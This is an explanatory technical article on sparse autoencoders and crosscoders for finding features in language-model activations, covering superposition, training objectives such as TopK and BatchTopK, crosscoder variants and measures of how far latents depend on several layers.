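# Crosscoders and sparse feature discovery in language models: how shared features are found, described and tested

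## Activations, superposition and sparse dictionaries

A language model computes with long lists of numbers that have no labels to show what they represent. In sparse feature discovery, researchers try to break these lists into parts that people can recognise, such as one that indicates the text is in Korean. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rebuilds the model's internal numbers from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. A crosscoder is a similar network that works on several layers or several models at once. Both depend on unproven hypotheses about how a language model stores information.

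### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every possible next token. Most current models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes them in terms that much later work has adopted. The model turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is made of simple units called neurons and processes each token separately. Each part reads the token's current vector and adds its result to it. This running vector is called the residual stream, and at any depth it equals the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added.

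An activation is the vector of numbers a model holds at one layer for one token. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers in each residual stream vector, so a text of a thousand tokens yields 26,000 activations. Larger models have vectors with tens of thousands of entries, but even there, many neurons share the stream's dimensions. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, a hundred neurons have added their outputs to the stream for every dimension it has.

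There is no particular reason to expect individual coordinates of the residual stream to be meaningful. If we rotated the whole space, and adjusted every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave identically. In an MLP, however, the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so there is some reason to expect features to align with neurons. The network would be easier to interpret if each neuron represented one thing.

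Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. According to the forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, every serious attempt to interpret neurons in realistic text or image models has found polysemantic ones.

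### Features as directions

If neurons are the wrong unit, something else has to be the right one. The usual candidate is a direction in activation space, which may run across many neurons at once. On the linear representation hypothesis, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set it out in *Toy Models of Superposition*, each feature has its own direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each weighted by how strongly it is present:

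$$x = a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + \dots + a_m f_m$$

Here $x$ is the activation, the $f_i$ are directions and the $a_i$ are strengths. Some early evidence came from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

A feature, in this context, is a property of the input that the model represents. This is hard to define precisely. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input as a feature, but that would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". They also considered counting only properties that humans understand, which would exclude anything a model has discovered and people have not. They settled loosely on properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, and acknowledged that this definition is slightly circular.

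The linear representation hypothesis can look true or false depending on which feature is tested. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers fitted linear probes, classifiers that read off one direction, to recover the board from the model's activations. Probes for "black" against "white" reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99%.

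The strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent *all* their features as directions, has counterexamples. Lee and colleagues list several, including the days of the week, whose representations form a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformers. The weak version, that *some* features are directions, has plenty of support, but it is very hard to refute, and evidence for one feature in one model does not carry over to other features or later models. The weak version is enough to make sparse dictionaries worth trying, but how much of a given activation they can account for remains an open question.

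### Superposition

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs far more features than that. The superposition hypothesis is that models store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature is present, the readings for others shift slightly. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, they seldom occur together, so there is little interference.

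Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in a toy network that had only two dimensions to represent five features of differing importance. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

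Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, consider $m$ features of which at most $k$ are present at a time. If any two directions overlap by less than $\varepsilon/k$, the $k$ features present can disturb any one reading by at most $\varepsilon$ in total. Random directions meet this condition once the number of dimensions is of the order of $k^2 \log m$. Since this depends on $m$ only through its logarithm, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. They also prove that the number of dimensions cannot be much lower if a linear probe has to be able to read each feature, but a nonlinear decoder needs only about $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions.

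Activation space has room for more features than dimensions, but whether trained language models use it this way is an empirical question. Polysemantic neurons alone are not enough to show that they do, because Bricken and colleagues found that such neurons also arise without superposition. Their example is a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly, but the other three tokens are equally likely the rest of the time, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires on both A and B, two tokens are always equally likely, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that fires on both features.

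### The sparse autoencoder

If activations really are sparse sums of many directions, one could try to recover the directions from a large pile of activations. An SAE does this with one hidden layer. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the encoder and decoder are

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

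and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The encoder takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries for each learned unit, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The decoder multiplies each unit's value by that unit's vector, called its decoder direction, and adds the results. The two $b$ terms are constant offsets. The first part of the loss is the squared error of the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the unit values times a constant $\lambda$, which pushes most of the values to zero. Training could lower this penalty by shrinking every value and lengthening every decoder direction to compensate, so the standard method fixes the directions at length one.

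The learned units of the dictionary are called latents, and the hope is that they match features, which are part of the model itself. The literature does not use the two terms consistently. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) make this distinction in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, while Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, use "feature" for the learned unit and so avoid having to define what a real feature would be. The distinction matters because someone who reports having "found a feature" has found a latent, which may not match a feature of the model.

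A small example shows the effect of the L1 penalty. The activations have two entries, and the dictionary has three directions, $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, with all offsets at zero. The activation $(1.2, 1.6)$ equals both $2d_3$ and $1.2d_1 + 1.6d_2$. Both have zero error, but the L1 sum is 2 for the first and 2.8 for the second, so the penalty favours the single latent. The activation $(2.2, 1.6)$ needs two latents. It equals both $d_1 + 2d_3$, with an L1 sum of 3, and $2.2d_1 + 1.6d_2$, with a sum of 3.8, so the penalty favours the version with $d_3$.

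The encoder has to compute these values in one step. For example, the three latents could have encoder weights $(1, -0.75)$, $(-1.33, 1)$ and $(0, 1.25)$. For $(2.2, 1.6)$ the weighted sums are 1, about −1.33 and 2. ReLU sets the negative sum to zero, and the decoder correctly returns $d_1 + 2d_3$. The encoder weights for $d_3$ are perpendicular to $d_1$ rather than parallel to $d_3$, so the presence of $d_1$ does not change the third latent's value. Garg and colleagues identify this as the condition that matters. With only two dimensions, the weights cannot also be perpendicular to $d_2$, so for $d_2 + 2d_3$ the encoder gives the third latent a value of 3.25 instead of 2. Real dictionaries have far more dimensions to work with, but their encoders are limited in the same way, because a single step only approximates the best sparse code.

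Bricken and colleagues tried several stronger algorithms for finding sparse codes but chose the SAE, partly because it can handle billions of activations and partly because they worried that a stronger method might extract information that the language model itself cannot access.

### Width, L0 and explained variance

A dictionary's width is the number of latents it has, which is three in the example above. In practice the width is often 16 to 64 times the length of the activation. For example, a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B at 32 times has 73,728 latents. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. The two activations in the example use one and two latents, so the L0 is 1.5.

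Explained variance measures the quality of the rebuilding. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, define it as

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x]\rVert_2^2}$$

so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation. A score of 0.7 means that the dictionary leaves 30% of the variation unexplained.

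That remainder can matter more than its size suggests. When Gao and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer of OpenAI's GPT-4 with the output of a 16-million-latent SAE, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. By a common measure, the SAE avoided 98.2% of the damage caused by setting the activations to zero, but zeroing a residual stream is so destructive that almost any replacement scores well by comparison.

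### From the L1 penalty to TopK and BatchTopK

The goal is to limit L0, the number of active latents. This number changes in jumps, so gradient-based training cannot reduce it directly and uses the L1 penalty instead. The L1 penalty grows with the size of every active latent, including those that should be active, so it holds all of them below their proper values. This side effect is called shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give the simplest case, a single latent whose correct value is 1. With $\lambda = 1$, training minimises $(1 - z)^2 + z$, and the minimum is at $z = 1/2$. By the same arithmetic, the activation $2d_3$ from the example is reconstructed as $1.5d_3$.

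Shrinkage also occurs in trained dictionaries. Gao and colleagues fixed which latents were active, then searched for the values that best reconstructed the activations. In SAEs trained with the L1 penalty, these values were on average higher than the encoder's. Using the corrected values closed only part of the gap to better methods, which suggests that the penalty also distorts which latents the SAE learns and selects.

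Their remedy was TopK, which drops the penalty altogether. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest latent values for each token and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses L0 directly and no penalty shrinks the values that are kept. The weakness is that $k$ is the same for every token. With $k = 1$, the reconstruction of $d_1 + 2d_3$ loses its $d_1$ part, while with $k = 2$, the activation $2d_3$ is given one more latent than it needs. Bolik and colleagues also point out that if "yellow shovel" should activate everything that "shovel" does plus something for "yellow", a dictionary with a fixed count cannot represent this, since each newly active latent displaces another.

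BatchTopK, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), pools the allowance across a batch of $n$ tokens, keeping the $n \times k$ largest latent values regardless of which tokens they belong to. A total allowance of three for the two activations above would give one latent to the first and two to the second, which is the right number for each. In practice, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection so that a token's result does not depend on the other tokens in the batch. The threshold is the smallest latent value kept in a batch, averaged over many batches.

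Bussmann and colleagues compared BatchTopK with TopK and with JumpReLU, in which each latent learns its own threshold. At matched sparsity, BatchTopK reconstructed the activations of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B more accurately than either. But on Gemma, with a dictionary of 16,384 latents, JumpReLU degraded the model's predictions less than BatchTopK did at two of the three sparsity levels tested. The case for using BatchTopK is therefore partly that it is convenient, since researchers can set the average L0 directly instead of searching for a penalty that produces it. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK for every SAE it trains.

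### Training without labels

All of these training rules are unsupervised, because the SAE receives only activations, a measure of error and a limit on how many latents may be active, with no concept labels. The Othello probes were supervised, so someone had to think of the distinction between "my piece" and "your piece" and label the boards accordingly. An SAE can find features that nobody thought to look for, but training identifies each latent only by an index number and its weights. A person, or more often another language model, has to read the texts that activate the latent and write a description, which may be wrong.

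A good score also doesn't guarantee that there are features to describe. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary could have a direction for every activation and rebuild each one perfectly with a single latent, but would tell us nothing. Korznikov and colleagues found on artificial data that less extreme dictionaries can also rebuild activations well while missing most of the features behind them. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact.

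### History

Sparse dictionaries are older than language models. Gao and colleagues trace them to Mallat and Zhang, who in 1993 introduced sparse coding with a dictionary that has more entries than the signal has dimensions, and to Olshausen and Field, who in 1996 learned the dictionary from data. Tibshirani described the shrinkage caused by L1 penalties in the same year, and Makhzani and Frey proposed the TopK rule in 2013. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, point to sparse sentence embeddings from 2018 as a forerunner in language. The current work began in 2023, when Bricken's team at the AI company Anthropic and a separate group around Hoagy Cunningham showed that SAEs trained on small language models yield latents people can interpret. Bricken's team used a one-layer model with 512 neurons and dictionaries of up to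 131,072 latents. In 2024, Anthropic trained a dictionary of 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were still activating at the end of training, and OpenAI trained its 16-million-latent dictionary on GPT-4, with 7% of the latents dead. Each of these dictionaries covered one place in one model. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) removed that restriction in October 2024 with *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*.

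## How a crosscoder learns one dictionary for many layers

A model may build a feature across several layers or carry it through many of them. Lindsey and colleagues designed the crosscoder so that one latent can represent such a feature in every layer where it occurs.

### Features that span layers

Because all layers add to the same residual stream, two neighbouring layers work almost like two halves of one wider layer, except that the later one also receives the earlier one's output. If a model has more layers than a computation has steps, it can split a step between two layers, so that neurons in layers 5 and 6, for example, each contribute part of the same feature. Lindsey and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition. An SAE trained on the output of just one of these layers would receive only part of the feature.

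Other features are complete at one layer and then remain in the residual stream. Lindsey and colleagues give a hypothetical example with five consecutive layers. Features 1 and 2 are present throughout, the MLPs in the third and fourth layers combine them into feature 3, and all three are still there in the fifth. Separate SAEs would need 13 latents, ten for features 1 and 2 (two at each of five layers) and three for feature 3, while an ideal crosscoder would need three in total. In a causal diagram of the SAE latents, most of the arrows would connect a feature to itself in the next layer.

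Researchers could also train separate SAEs and then group the latents that are active on the same tokens. Lindsey and colleagues expect this to be difficult, mainly because SAE training is partly random. A crosscoder does the grouping during training.

### The training objective

A crosscoder has one encoder matrix and one decoder matrix for each layer. With $x^l$ as the activation at layer $l$, it computes

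$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{l} W_{\text{enc}}^{l}\, x^{l} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^{l} = W_{\text{dec}}^{l}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}^{l}$$

and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{l} \lVert x^{l} - \hat{x}^{l} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} z_i \sum_{l} \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{l} \rVert_2 .$$

For each token, every layer's encoder gives one number per latent. The crosscoder adds these numbers across the layers before applying the offset and ReLU, so each latent has one value per token, $z_i$, shared by all layers. Each layer's decoder then multiplies this value by its own direction for the latent, so the same latent can add a different vector to each layer's reconstruction.

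In a model with two layers and two numbers in each activation, a feature might point along $(1, 0)$ in layer 1 and $(0, 1)$ in layer 2. When the feature has strength 2, the activations are $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$. A latent with encoder weights $(0.5, 0)$ and $(0, 0.5)$ gets 1 from each layer, for a value of 2. If its decoder directions are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, it rebuilds both activations exactly. Encoder weights of $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 0)$ give the same value and the same loss, although the latent then reads only layer 1.

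In a crosscoder, the length (norm) of a latent's decoder vector for each layer measures how strongly the latent writes to that layer, so these lengths cannot be fixed at one as they are in an SAE. With free lengths, training could lower the sparsity penalty by shrinking a latent's value and lengthening its decoder vectors to compensate. To prevent this, the penalty multiplies each latent's value by the sum of its decoder norms across layers.

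The crosscoder's loss uses the sum of a latent's decoder norms across layers. An alternative is to treat the decoder vectors as one long vector and use its length, the square root of the sum of the squared norms. For a latent with norm 1 in each of four layers, the sum is 4 and the root is 2. The norms of four separate SAE latents, each with norm 1, would also add up to 4, so using the sum makes the crosscoder's loss comparable to that of a set of SAEs. The sum also favours latents that affect few layers. If a latent has norm 1 at one layer, adding a norm of 0.1 at another raises the sum by 0.1 but the root by only 0.005, so the root does little to discourage small norms in layers where the latent is not needed. Lindsey and colleagues used the sum in all their experiments, but they note that the root gives a better trade-off between error and the number of active latents, and may be preferable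 when layer-specific latents do not matter.

Some later crosscoders replace the penalty with BatchTopK. The equations also work if $l$ runs over models instead of layers, which is how researchers compare a base model with its fine-tuned version.

### One direction or one firing pattern

The use of a single dictionary for every layer predates the crosscoder. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained one on BERT, a 12-layer model. They treated each layer's activation as a separate example and used an iterative algorithm to find its sparse code. A latent in their dictionary has one fixed direction and a separate value at each layer, so they could follow a token through the model and see at which layers the latent became active.

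One of the latents Yun and colleagues found responded to the word "left". At the bottom of the model, its strongest examples mixed several senses, such as the left hand and a left halfback. By layer 4, all of them used "left" as a verb, as in "he left the estate". Yun and colleagues then used the latent's value at layer 4 to decide whether "left" was a verb in sentences that people had labelled. This gave an F1 score, which combines the share of positive answers that are right with the share of true cases found, of 96.5%. A BERT model fine-tuned to tag parts of speech scored 96.3%. Another latent responded to converted measurements such as "56 inches (140 cm)". None of its 200 strongest examples fitted this pattern at layers 4 and 6, but 64.5% did at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10.

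Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, repeated the approach with a modern SAE, mainly on the Pythia family of small open models. They expected a latent to become active at some layer and stay active in the layers above, since the residual stream preserves information. Across ten million tokens, most latents were active at several layers, but for any one token a latent was usually active at a single layer, which varied with the token. A latent's spread over layers for a single token was only about 1 to 10% of its spread over all tokens. Lawson and colleagues concluded that representation drift, in which information changes form as it moves through the layers, is a significant obstacle to this method.

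Under the fixed-direction approach, two layers share a feature if it has the same direction in both. A crosscoder instead groups whatever is present on the same tokens, even if its direction changes between layers. In the two-layer example above, the feature's directions are perpendicular, so a fixed-direction dictionary would need two latents for it, while a crosscoder needs one.

The trade-off is that each crosscoder latent has only one value per token, so researchers cannot see at which layer it became active for that token. A latent for the verb "left" might have a small decoder norm at the bottom of the model and a large one at layer 4, but those norms are the same for every token. Lawson and colleagues began with a design much like a crosscoder and dropped it partly for this reason. They also doubted that one code should describe every layer, since early layers mostly represent the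 token itself, while later layers may hold complex information about its context.

### One dictionary for 18 layers

Lindsey and colleagues tested the crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. They rescaled each layer's activations so that all layers counted about equally in the loss. For each compute budget, they tried different numbers of latents and training steps and kept the best combination.

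How a crosscoder compares with per-layer SAEs depends on whether they have the same number of latents or the same training compute. A crosscoder latent needs encoder and decoder weights at all 18 layers, so a crosscoder with 100,000 latents takes about as much compute to train as 18 SAEs with 100,000 latents each. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, which means the layers contain a lot of duplicated structure. With the same compute, the SAEs did better, and at large budgets the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute to reach the same loss.

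The crosscoder's advantage was largest when Lindsey and colleagues counted the latents needed to describe a token across the whole model. This count adds up the active latents of all 18 SAEs, so a feature that persists through every layer counts 18 times for the SAEs and once for the crosscoder. The result confirms that the crosscoder removes duplicates, but it does not show that the crosscoder describes any single layer better.

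A total over layers can also hide large differences between them. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a crosscoder with 1,536 latents that covers 17 points in TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a very small model that writes children's stories. The paper measures how much of the model's predictive performance remains when the crosscoder's reconstruction replaces the real activations. A score of 1 means all of it remains, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than setting the activations to zero. The score was above 0.9 in the first layer and 0.13 in the last. The crosscoder had only twice as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, so a larger one might do better.

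To see which layers the latents write to, Lindsey and colleagues plotted the decoder norms of 50 random latents from the 18-layer crosscoder. Most peaked at one layer and weakened on both sides. Some dropped off suddenly, but many faded gradually and still had substantial norms in most or all layers. Cross-layer superposition would produce a gradual rise, but so would one layer creating the feature and the next amplifying it. Lindsey and colleagues say that telling these apart would require analyzing the circuits involved. They present all of this work as preliminary, and their impression that crosscoder latents are about as interpretable as SAE latents is anecdotal.

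### How far directions drift

If a feature simply stayed in the residual stream, its direction would not change. Lindsey and colleagues compared the decoder directions of 36 random latents across layers and found that most were much more stable than chance would predict but still drifted substantially, even between layers where the decoder norm stayed high. The amount of drift varied a lot between latents. One kept nearly the same direction wherever it was strong, while another persisted through the whole model but changed direction rapidly.

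Other researchers have found drift without using crosscoders. They derive a concept's direction separately at each layer, usually from contrasting sets of texts, and compare the directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), the cosine (ignoring its sign) fell from about 0.5 for layers two apart to near chance for layers eight apart, in all four models. One exception was the direction for a risk-taking persona, which still had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 for layers 14 to 16 apart. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.285 between a concept's directions at the first and last layers of the stretch in which it takes shape.

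One possible explanation is that many directions rotate together from layer to layer. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained 12-layer models similar to GPT-2 Small and fitted a rotation to ordinary activations, without using information about concepts. In the earlier part of the network, this rotation accounted for most of how concept directions moved between layers, with an $R^2$ of 0.93. If this held generally, a fixed-direction dictionary plus one rotation per layer could do much of what a crosscoder does. But when Lawson and colleagues translated each layer into coordinates closer to those of the final layer before applying their SAE, latents still tended to be active at a single layer for a given token. Their translations came from a tool for predicting the next token, however, and may not be the best for aligning concepts.

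Lindsey and colleagues found some evidence about what changes a feature's direction across layers by training a crosscoder on a single MLP. The crosscoder reads the residual stream just before the MLP and reconstructs both that stream and the MLP's output. The decoder norms separated the latents clearly into those that helped reconstruct only the stream, only the output, or both. The two decoder directions of a latent in the last group tended to be similar, but only weakly and with a lot of variation. This suggests that the MLP passes on many existing features along a new direction.

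The latents that wrote only to the output are candidates for features that the MLP computes. One of these latents responded to words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional". The latents that contributed most to it each responded to one such word in a particular context.

### Which layers a latent may read

The crosscoder in the 18-layer comparison is acausal, meaning that its latents can read from and write to any layer. A latent can therefore use information from layer 12 to help rebuild the activation at layer 3, even though the model computes layer 3 first. This is acceptable for listing features but a problem for explaining how one feature leads to another. The main variants restrict the encoder or the decoder.

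| Variant | A latent reads | A latent writes to |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | all layers | all layers |
| Weakly causal | one layer | that layer and all later layers |
| Strictly causal | the residual stream at one layer | the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later MLPs |
| Pre/post-MLP | the residual stream before one MLP | that residual stream and the MLP's output |
| Windowed | a few neighbouring layers | the same layers |

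The term "causal crosscoder" has no fully standard meaning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses it for a crosscoder that reads only the current layer and earlier ones, while *Interactions between crosscoder features* uses it for crosscoders that predict later layers from earlier ones.

A weakly causal latent can use only what the model has already computed. In experiments by Lindsey and colleagues, weakly causal crosscoders used compute slightly more efficiently than acausal ones and slightly less efficiently than separate SAEs. They needed three to four times as many latents as acausal crosscoders to reach the same loss. Most of their compute goes to the decoder, and since few latents are active on any token, code that skips the inactive ones could reduce the total compute, possibly below that of separate SAEs.

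The cross-layer transcoder is the strictly causal version of a crosscoder, and it does not have to reconstruct its input. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, uses it in place of a model's MLPs to trace circuits.

Lindsey and colleagues tried windowed crosscoders in the hope of keeping most of the benefit with less compute, and found that the loss improved roughly in proportion as the window grew from one layer to all 18. No intermediate width therefore offered a particularly good trade-off between loss and compute. This fits the decoder norms, which fade gradually across layers and so don't suggest where a window should end.

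The weakly causal version has seen the most use on larger models. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) used one with ten million latents to study how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. They found ten latents that track the number of characters so far in the current line, each covering a range of counts that overlaps with the next latent's range.

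Google DeepMind has released weakly causal crosscoders for all five sizes of its open Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each covers only four layers, between 25% and 85% of the way through the model, and has up to about a million latents. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain that in a straightforward implementation, the parameter count and computation both grow with the square of the number of layers. By computing only with active latents, they made computation grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead.

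McDougall and colleagues also saved time by starting each crosscoder from SAEs they had already trained. Combining latents from the four layers produced many duplicates, as in the example of 13 latents for three features. To avoid these, they went through the layers from first to last, and each time they chose a latent, they excluded the most similar ones in later layers. The decoder directions stayed fairly close to their starting points during training. They take this as a sign that latents from single-layer SAEs are good approximations of what a crosscoder needs to learn, although training may also tend to stay near wherever it starts.

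### Whether latents depend on many layers

Decoder norms show where a latent writes, but its value depends on what the encoder reads. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, measure the two separately. For a latent with decoder norm $N_l$ at layer $l$, the norm coherence is

$$c^{\text{n}} = \frac{\sum_l N_l}{\max_l N_l}.$$

For functional coherence, they set the crosscoder's input from one layer to zero, leave the other layers as they are, and record the average relative change in the latent's value. If $S_l$ is this change for layer $l$, then

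$$c^{\text{f}} = \frac{\sum_l S_l}{\max_l S_l}.$$

Both measures range from 1, when everything depends on one layer, to the number of layers, when all layers matter equally. Suppose a latent in a four-layer crosscoder has the same decoder norm at every layer. It writes equally to all four, so its norm coherence is 4. If removing the four layers in turn changes its value by 0.9, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, its functional coherence is only $1.1 / 0.9 \approx 1.22$, because its value comes mostly from one layer.

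Demou and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on eight middle layers of each of four open models: GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. They used BatchTopK with an average of 64 active latents per token. On Pythia-410M, average norm coherence was above 7 out of 8, but average functional coherence was only about 2. Most latents wrote to nearly all the layers but took their values from only one or two.

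The training objective allows this. In the two-layer example, the latent that reads half its value from each layer has a functional coherence of 2, and the latent that reads only layer 1 has a functional coherence of 1. Both have the same decoder and the same loss, so training does not favor the one that reads both layers.

Low functional coherence scores show that decoder norms are poor evidence about where a latent gets its value. A latent may read one layer and write to the other seven whatever usually occurs there at the same time. The feature can still be present in the other layers when the score is low. Weakly causal latents read one layer by design, so all of them would score 1. On the residual stream, even a feature that two layers build together is complete after the second, and a latent can read all of it there.

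The standard crosscoders also did poorly on more practical tests. In the probing test, Demou and colleagues used six classification tasks, such as identifying a news story's topic or a text's language. For each task, they picked the single latent that best separated the classes and measured its F1 score on new texts. The table gives averages over the six tasks.

| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Factorised | Factorised and masked |
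|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The standard crosscoder was slightly ahead of the SAEs on GPT-2 Small but 13 to 18 points behind on the other three models. Its reconstructions were worse on all four. On Gemma 2 2B, its squared error was about twice that of the SAEs, and it explained 78% of the variance, compared with 87% for the SAEs.

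Some of the reconstruction gap is expected, because the crosscoder has to reconstruct eight layers with 64 active latents, while an SAE with the same settings can use 64 for one layer. If training compute is counted as in the 18-layer experiment, a crosscoder also needs about as much as eight SAEs of the same width. In that experiment too, SAEs did better than crosscoders trained with the same compute. But the limit of 64 cannot be the main cause of the gap, because the factorised crosscoders in the last two columns had the same limit and explained 86% of the variance on Gemma.

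### Factorisation and layer masking

Demou and colleagues attribute the low functional coherence to two gaps in the standard design. Nothing connects a latent's weights at one layer to its weights at another, and nothing penalises a latent for relying on only one layer. Their version, the fmxcoder, addresses both gaps.

It first ties the layers together by factorising the weights. All the encoder weights form a three-dimensional array, with one axis for the entries of the activation, one for the latents and one for the layers. In the simpler of the two factorisations that they tested, the weight for entry $j$, latent $i$ and layer $l$ is

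$$E_{jil} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} W_{jr}\, U_{ir}\, V_{lr} .$$

Each term $r$ has a direction in activation space ($W$) and a pattern of strengths across layers ($V$), and each latent has its own mixture of these terms ($U$). All latents therefore share the same set of directions and layer patterns. The decoder has a similar factorisation. The results in the table come from a more flexible version called a tensor ring, in which the same layer pattern can act differently for different latents.

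Such factorisations are called low-rank, because a small $R$ limits which weights are possible. Demou and colleagues chose $R$ so that the fmxcoder has as many parameters as the standard crosscoder, which gives 5,866 terms for GPT-2 Small. The limit is mild here, since with 768 entries and eight layers, $768 \times 8 = 6{,}144$ terms are enough to represent any weights exactly. The simpler factorisation probably helps less by ruling weights out than by changing how training updates them, since an update to a shared direction or pattern affects many latents and layers at once.

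The fmxcoder then adds random layer masking. For each token, training sets each layer's input to zero with a probability of 5%, but the crosscoder still has to rebuild the original activations at every layer. This penalizes latents that rely on one layer. In the two-layer example, the latent that reads only layer 1 falls to zero whenever training masks that layer, and the total squared error is 8. The latent that reads both layers falls to 1 when training masks one of them, and the error is 2. Averaged over all possible masks, the error is 0.40 for the first latent and 0.21 for the second, so training now favors the latent that reads both layers.

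Factorisation alone did not raise functional coherence, which stayed near 2 on Pythia-410M. Adding masking roughly doubled it, but masking did not have this effect on a standard crosscoder. Demou and colleagues suggest that without shared weights, masking can only adjust a latent's weights at the layers it already uses and cannot extend it to new ones.

Masking made the latents depend on more layers, but it lowered the probing scores by about five to nine points. The scores were still higher than those of the SAEs and the standard crosscoders. The factorised crosscoders without masking had the highest probing scores, even though their latents depended on as few layers as those of the standard crosscoders. Low functional coherence therefore cannot be the main reason that standard crosscoders did badly on the probing test.

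The case for masking is that latents with high functional coherence seem more meaningful. In the Gemma 2 2B fmxcoder, high-scoring examples included latents for US states and cities (6.9), negative words such as "regret" and "gruesome" (7.0), and supernatural beings (6.7). Latents for digits, closing brackets and short fragments of words scored 1.0. These examples all had norm coherence between 5.5 and 7.4, so decoder norms alone would not have distinguished the two groups.

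Demou and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to judge from each latent's strongest examples whether it represents a meaningful concept or a surface pattern such as punctuation. For Gemma 2 2B, the number of latents with a clear concept rose from 405 in the standard crosscoder to 3,319 in the masked fmxcoder. For the other three models, it rose from a range of 128–399 to 1,195–2,045, still a small part of the 16,384 latents, and the number of surface patterns rose too. The comparison leaves out the factorised crosscoder without masking, so it does not show how much masking contributed to the improvement.

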